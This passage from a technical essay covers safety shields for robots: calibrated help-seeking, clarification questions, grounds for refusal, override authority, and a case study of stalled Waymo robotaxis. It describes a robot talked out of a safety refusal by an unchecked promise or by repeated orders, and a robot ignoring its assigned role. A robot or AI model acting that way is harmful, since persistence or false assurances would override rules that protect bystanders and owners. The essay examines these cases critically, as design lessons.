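A high score means the model had little confidence in the right answer. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate $\varepsilon$ and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off $\hat q$ is the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$. If exactly one option remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

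With 19 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the cut-off is the 18th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the courier keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. When the nurse says "take the box to the Ward", the model gives the blue box 0.55 and the red box 0.35. Both options remain, so the courier asks which box she means. If she says "take the small box", the model might give the blue box 0.85 and the red box 0.08. Only the blue box remains, so the courier takes it.

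The method works because the new situation is a random draw from the same source as the examples, so its score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. It ranks from first to 18th with probability 18/20, and in those cases the robot keeps the correct option. This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, though the robot may then ask more often.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of examples the designer might have collected, but an operator wants a guarantee for the one set in use. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a stricter cut-off so that the guarantee holds for 99% of such sets. By their formula, a designer who wants 90% has to calibrate for about 93%.

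For a task with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by the step where the model had the least confidence in the correct action, so the guarantee covers the whole task. In experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

The guarantee assumes that the example situations resemble the real ones and that people always answer correctly. It also counts all failures equally. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when one of the bowls is metal. A robot with a 10% failure rate could meet its guarantee and still start a fire, so a shield also has to check the chosen action. SafeGate (2026) also asks when information is missing, but it decides by fixed rules and has no such statistical guarantee.

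### Checking the rules before asking

A robot can give the wrong impression by asking a clarifying question too early. Jackson and Williams describe a robot that is told to punch Sean and asks which Sean. The question suggests that the robot is willing to punch one of them, even if it would eventually refuse. Many dialogue systems make this mistake because they ask as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before checking the command against any rules.

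To measure the effect, Jackson and Williams showed people videos of a humanoid robot in a laboratory with two computers. Participants first rated how acceptable it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how acceptable they thought the robot would find it. One group then watched a person tell the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other watched a person tell it to knock the computer over. In both videos, the robot asked whether the person meant the left or right computer. Participants then gave their ratings again.

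The researchers found that the question about knocking over a computer made the robot seem more willing to do it and weakened the participants' own objections. However, the two groups heard different orders as well as different questions, so the different orders may explain part of the change.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) reverses the sequence. The program simulates every possible meaning of a command and discards those that the robot can't or may not carry out. If several meanings remain, the robot asks only about those. If one remains, the robot says that it is assuming this meaning and starts. If none remains, it explains what is wrong with each. In an experiment with participants, this approach reduced both of the earlier problems.

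Suppose one box at the Dock contains medicine and the other contains linen, and the nurse tells the courier to take "the box" through the Passage. Only the linen is allowed through, so the courier assumes she means the linen, announces that it is taking that box, and sets off. If she meant the medicine, the courier has made a useless trip but broken no rule, and the announcement gives her a chance to correct it. If the delivery is urgent, it would be better to ask her which box she means before leaving.

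KnowNo could use the same filter. The designer would also have to remove forbidden options from the calibration examples, because the guarantee requires the program to treat those examples and new situations the same way.

### Grounds for refusing

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command. The courier examples are not from the paper.

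| Condition | A reason for the courier to refuse |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | It has no instructions for sorting medicine |
| Capacity | Its wheels can't climb stairs |
| Priority and timing | It is already making a more urgent delivery |
| Social role | A visitor has no right to send it anywhere |
| Permissibility | The trip would break the passage rule |

One robot accepts a goal if it has an obligation to the speaker and no permission to leave the goal undone. It always has permission to leave unsafe goals undone. A supervisor can give ordinary commands, but only an administrator can set certain reserved goals. A hospital could treat exceptions to safety rules as reserved goals.

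In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues give one example of a robot ignoring roles. A care-home resident asks the robot to come to her room, and it goes, although its job is to be available in the common area. The request is harmless and the robot should help her, but she doesn't have the authority to reassign it.

Briggs and Scheutz also demonstrate how a person can talk a robot out of a refusal. A person orders a small humanoid robot standing at an edge to walk forward. It refuses because there is nothing ahead to support it. The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it and gives the order again, and the robot walks.

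The promise works as an exception to the safety rule. The published rule doesn't limit who may state an exception, require it to be true, or specify when it ends. This is acceptable in a demonstration where only the robot can get hurt. A hospital courier robot would need all three conditions, because otherwise anyone could send it through the Passage by promising to watch the medicine.

### How people react to a refusal

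Briggs and colleagues review experiments in which people told a small robot to knock over towers of coloured cans. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout. When a participant arrived, the robot was just finishing the red tower. It obeyed orders to knock over the other towers but protested when told to knock over the red one, and eventually showed signs of distress. It gave in after three repeated requests.

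Nearly all participants responded to the robot's protest by turning to other towers, unless they had left the red tower until last. Those who returned to the red tower usually repeated the order, but a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot complied. The effect also appeared with a robot that didn't look human and with text instead of speech.

A robot's protest therefore discourages some people, but a robot that gives in after a fixed number of refusals rewards persistence. A shield should treat a repeated request the same way it treated the first, unless the facts or permissions have changed.

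The wording of a refusal matters too. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two students a board game. When one student left the room, the other either asked for a hint about how to win or told the robot to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot refused with either a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke that called the request wrong. Every participant watched all four combinations of request and refusal.

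| Request | Refusal by question | Refusal by rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right | Too harsh |
| Looking in the wallet | Not harsh enough | About right |

There was overwhelming evidence that the rebuke was too harsh a response to the hint, but only weak evidence for the other three results. Only the rebuke in response to the hint clearly made participants like the robot less. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the force of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request, and that a robot should choose the milder wording when in doubt. Participants only rated someone else's conversation, so the study doesn't show whether either refusal would have changed what the student did next.

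A nurse who orders a delivery has done nothing wrong, so the courier has no reason to use either of these refusals. It only has to explain why the delivery has stopped and what she can do about it.

### The courier's message

Suppose a person has been standing in the Corridor for five minutes. The weaker corridor rule and the original passage rule both apply, without the exception for long waits. The courier sends this message to the nurse who ordered the medicine:

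> The courier is at the Dock with medicine for the Ward and can't deliver it. It may not enter the Corridor while it sees a person there, and someone has been standing there since 14:05. The only other route is the Passage, and the courier may not take medicine through it. You can ask the person to leave the Corridor, and the courier will then deliver the medicine without a new order. You can also collect the medicine from the Dock, using your staff card to open the box. Or you can ask the duty pharmacist to permit one trip through the Passage, since Ward staff can't give this permission. Until then, the courier will wait at the Dock with the box locked. If it still has the medicine at 14:20, it will call the duty pharmacist. It will not use the Passage without the pharmacist's permission.

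The two rules in the second paragraph come from the core, and the fact that no other route exists comes from the map. The message leaves out the camera rule because that rule isn't in the core. The options come from outside the core, so the hospital has to list them in advance or use a program that searches for repairs. Options that keep every rule come first because a busy reader may take the first one that works.

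### Asking as a safeguard

Asking for permission is a safeguard only if the person who answers reads the requests. Suppose the courier asks to go through the Passage ten times a day, and the pharmacist has a good reason to refuse one request in 200. If she approves everything without looking, she makes a mistake only once every 20 days. She also saves time and keeps every delivery moving, so she will probably fall into the habit. The passage rule then no longer protects the medicine, although everyone believes it does.

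Careless answers also weaken KnowNo's guarantee. Suppose a robot asks about a share $a$ of its single-step tasks and gets a correct answer with probability $r$. It can fail because it has dropped the correct option or because the person answers wrongly, so its failure rate is at most

$$\varepsilon + a(1-r).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $a = 0.4$, the limit is 12% if people answer correctly 95% of the time and 26% if they answer correctly only 60% of the time.

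The best remedy is to ask less often. If the pharmacist keeps approving the same exception and a review finds it harmless, the hospital should write it into the rules. If the review finds that some approvals were mistakes, the courier should stop offering that option, or the hospital should require a reason for each approval.

The person with authority may also be unable to see the scene. The pharmacist can permit a trip through the Passage, but she can't see from her office whether someone has left the far door open. The courier may need her permission and a report on the door from a porter in the Passage, who can't permit the trip. It should also check whatever it can with its own sensors just before it moves, because a report may be out of date after two minutes.

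A permission should be limited to a specific rule, box and number of trips, and it should have an expiry time. Entering and leaving the Passage take one move each, so a permission that expires between them can cause a breach. The shield can prevent this by including the remaining time in the game and blocking the courier from entering unless the permission will last until the courier is out.

Withdrawing a permission is harder to handle. If the pharmacist can withdraw it even during a trip, the withdrawal is a possible move by the environment in the game. Entering the Passage could then always lead to a breach, so the shield would never allow it. The strict corridor rule kept the courier at the Dock for the same reason. A withdrawal should therefore stop the courier from entering the Passage but let it finish a trip it has already begun.

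Often nobody answers. Silence must not count as permission, because a broken network or a phone in sleep mode would then disable the rule. In the game, a reply is a move that the environment may never make. The courier must therefore be able to keep its safety rules without a reply, and the specification may rely on one only for making the delivery. If the delivery depends on a reply, "somebody answers within ten minutes" is an environment assumption, and the hospital has to make it true by putting someone on duty.

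Waiting forever for an answer is another livelock, so each request needs a time limit and a next step for when it expires. The courier's message goes first to the nurse, then to the pharmacist at 14:20. If the pharmacist hasn't answered by 14:40, the courier could cancel the delivery and call a porter to collect the box. These times depend on the medicine. If it has to stay cold, even 15 minutes at the Dock may be too long, so the courier needs a refrigerated box or an earlier deadline.

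### Rules that a user should not override

People disagree about whether there should be rules that no user can override. The case for letting people override any rule is that designers can't foresee every situation. Someone at the scene may see that a rule serves no purpose there, and a refusal can do harm if a patient is waiting. People also work around machines that refuse requests. A nurse could carry the medicine through the Passage herself or push the courier through by hand, and neither would leave a record. An official override at least records who used it and why.

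However, the person who gives the order often doesn't bear the risk. The nurse wants the medicine, but the courier might hit the person in the Corridor. Users can also be mistaken, under pressure or malicious. Jackson and Williams mention a study in which children abused robots unprompted. Briggs and colleagues give the example of an order to walk off a cliff. A refusal alerts the speaker if the order is a mistake, and protects the robot's owner if it is malicious.

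The rules can reasonably be divided by who or what they protect. The passage rule protects the medicine, which is the pharmacist's responsibility, so she can grant an exception. The corridor rule protects whoever is in the corridor. Neither the nurse nor the pharmacist can accept a risk on that person's behalf, so this rule should stay closed to exceptions. The rules about who can grant exceptions and how they are recorded should stay closed too, because anyone who could override those could override everything else.

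A closed rule will sometimes be wrong. For the courier, the consequences are minor because a nurse can fetch the medicine on foot. They are more serious for a robot working where people can't go, such as inside a damaged reactor, so its designers have to put more effort into writing exceptions in advance.

Orders that make a robot more cautious need less authority. Any visitor should be able to stop the courier if it can stop safely where it is. But a visitor can abuse this power by repeatedly pressing the stop button, which can block a delivery as effectively as a person who never leaves the Corridor.

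## Stopped robotaxis as evidence on fallback and escalation

Robotaxis probably provide the largest public record of robots that stop and ask a person for help. A company with thousands of them has to plan for hundreds stopping at once, as well as for individual stops. The makers keep their software private, and no outsider is known to have found temporal-logic shields in it, so the record is evidence about fallback and escalation but not about any shield algorithm.

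Most of the documented cases involve Waymo. When a Waymo car can't determine how to proceed, it automatically contacts a remote assistance team. A staff member advises it on the safest action without taking control, and the car then usually drives on, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the team had 70 operators for about 3,000 vehicles, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

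### What counts as a safe stop

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, calls the end point of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". It defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car can meet this definition by pulling over or by stopping in its lane. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach this condition by themselves.

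The definition covers the risk of a crash but not the risk of blocking an ambulance. It also applies to one car at a time, so it doesn't cover the combined effect of hundreds of cars that each stop for a good reason.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

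In January 2026, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual level, and answers slow down |
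| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and begins parking or recalling the remaining cars |

Like the courier, the cars waited until somebody answered, but some of them were waiting at intersections.

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Together the stops lasted at least 53 hours. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the remaining vehicles. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. Some news reports mistakenly counted each stop as a separate car and reported more than 1,500 stalled cars.

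The effects on emergency services came up at a city hearing in March. According to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one was on hold for 53 minutes. A state law gave operators until July 2026 to start connecting such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

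Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking to address, which is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute ambulance delay. The timeline and the stop counts are the company's own account, not a regulator's findings.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. On this view, having a car stop and send a request was a reasonable design for one car, but Waymo wasn't prepared for so many requests at once.

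### How a rare question becomes a blockage

Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote operators, which is close to the ratio Waymo gave. If each answer takes one minute, the operators can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car sends a request once every two hours on an ordinary day, about seven requests arrive per minute and hardly any car has to wait.

During a power cut, each car asks once every 20 minutes. Now 40 requests arrive per minute, twice as many as the operators can answer. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per minute and $c$ operators each answer $\mu$ of them per minute, then for $\lambda > c\mu$ the backlog after $t$ minutes is about

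$$(\lambda - c\mu)\,t.$$

After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes for its turn. If requests keep arriving at this rate, the wait grows without limit.

In a real fleet it eventually levels off, because a stopped car asks no new questions. With $N$ cars that each drive for $T$ minutes between questions, the time from question to answer settles at

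$$W = \frac{N}{c\mu} - T.$$

Here that is $800/20 - 20 = 20$ minutes. Each car is stopped for as long as it drives, so about 400 cars are stopped at any moment, even though no car sends more than one request per 20 minutes of driving.

Doubling the staff would only just match demand, and requests would still queue whenever several came in together. Cutting requests to one per hour of driving would work better, because only about 13 would arrive per minute. One of Waymo's changes reduces the number of confirmations the cars request by letting staff mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context.

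Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. In the example, nearly 100 cars would be stopped after five minutes and about 375 after 55 minutes, roughly the time Waymo took to suspend its service. An early alert therefore helps only if someone acts on it within minutes. Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representatives didn't tell the hearing how many people it had added.

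The order in which operators answer requests also matters. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free certain cars first. Operators who answer requests in order of arrival could spend their time on cars that are still blocked.

### Cars that could not leave

On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars instead got stuck in traffic after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge drew large crowds, and unplanned road closures made the traffic worse. Dozens of cars were stranded in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number affected at around a dozen.

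Waiting was a safe fallback only until the car's battery ran down, after which remote staff could not get the car moving with advice. A designer could make the fallback depend on the remaining charge, so that the car leaves or parks out of the way before the battery runs out. That wouldn't have freed a car already boxed in by traffic, so the company would also have to keep cars away from places where traffic could trap them.

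SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reports that a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving round it. Human drivers gradually realised that the line wasn't moving and overtook it. Waiting behind a stopped car is normally sensible, but these robotaxis were waiting behind one that was not going to move.

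Remote advice can also fail when the car has no manoeuvre for following it. In Redwood City, California, the highway patrol had turned all the traffic around, but a Waymo couldn't turn around. A Waymo employee asked for police to drive it away and arrange transport for its passenger. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which the company relied on first responders. In Austin in March 2026, a police officer moved a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The Autopian credited the officer and the ambulance driver with preventing a significant delay.

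In these cases, the last step of the escalation was a person at the scene who could move the car. The police and firefighters who did so had other work and hadn't agreed to be on call for the company. At the March hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on these responders.

### Stops that end too soon

Robotaxis have also moved when they should have stayed stopped. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, mentions in this context that the software has features to avoid impeding buses. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a measure against blocking the road contributed to the violations.

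By November 2026 the regulator was investigating further violations, most of which happened after the update, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times).

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls. One followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signaled the car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car drove in and hit another vehicle. Reuters confirms the basic account. A federal crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut probably describes the same crash, which happened in Austin at 8 miles per hour with no reported injuries.

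An officer's instruction overrides the ordinary rule that a driver may go when the way is clear. The car seems to have ranked the two correctly at first, since it stopped, but it then stopped applying the instruction when it could no longer see the officer. In LTL, a designer could write the intended rule as

$$G\big(\mathit{halt} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{enter}\ W\ \mathit{release})\big).$$

Here $W$ is "weak until", which requires the car to stay out of the intersection until an officer releases it, or forever if nobody does. A rule that only forbade entering while the car detects a halt signal would have permitted the crash. But the stricter rule creates a livelock if the officer walks away without waving the car on, so the car also needs a time limit after which it requests help. Waymo finished installing its own correction on 6 November but hasn't published how it works.

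The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes and followed an earlier one. In a recall report from July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed entries into construction zones to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the zone, or to both. The first cause is a ranking error, in which avoiding one danger led the car into another. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 such incidents.

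Waymo took its cars off the freeways, made changes and resumed freeway trips in the summer. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it recorded 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. In another incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing all the traffic behind them. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this police tactic puzzled him the first time he met it, but he slowed down anyway because the police car had its lights on.

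California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company withdrew them from freeways nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for its 4,488 vehicles. The temporary remedy blocks every freeway trip, including those nowhere near a closed lane. This restriction is severe, but it's hard to choose a narrower one when the car can't reliably recognise the situation it has to avoid.

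### Counting stops

None of these reports gives a failure rate. Judging whether eleven closed-lane incidents is a lot would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars avoided in the same weeks. Dividing the 1,593 stops in San Francisco by the 7,000 dark signals would also be misleading, because Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and because a car that stopped at a dark signal may have crossed it a few minutes later.

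A stop may also have prevented a crash, and a video of a stalled car can't show what would have happened if it had driven on. Waymo adds that, without an expert review of each stop, it can't always determine whether the car needed the help it received. Waymo claims 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but that figure doesn't include delayed ambulances.

Incidents reach the news when they block a street or someone films them, so news coverage leaves out less visible successes and failures. Waymo first claimed that its stop data was confidential, then released the figures for the power cut while reserving the claim for its regular reports. At the March hearing, it declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

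The reports show that certain failures are possible, and Waymo has explained how the largest one happened. Measuring how often a fallback is unnecessary would require a record of every request for help, including the car's position, how long it waited and the answer it received.
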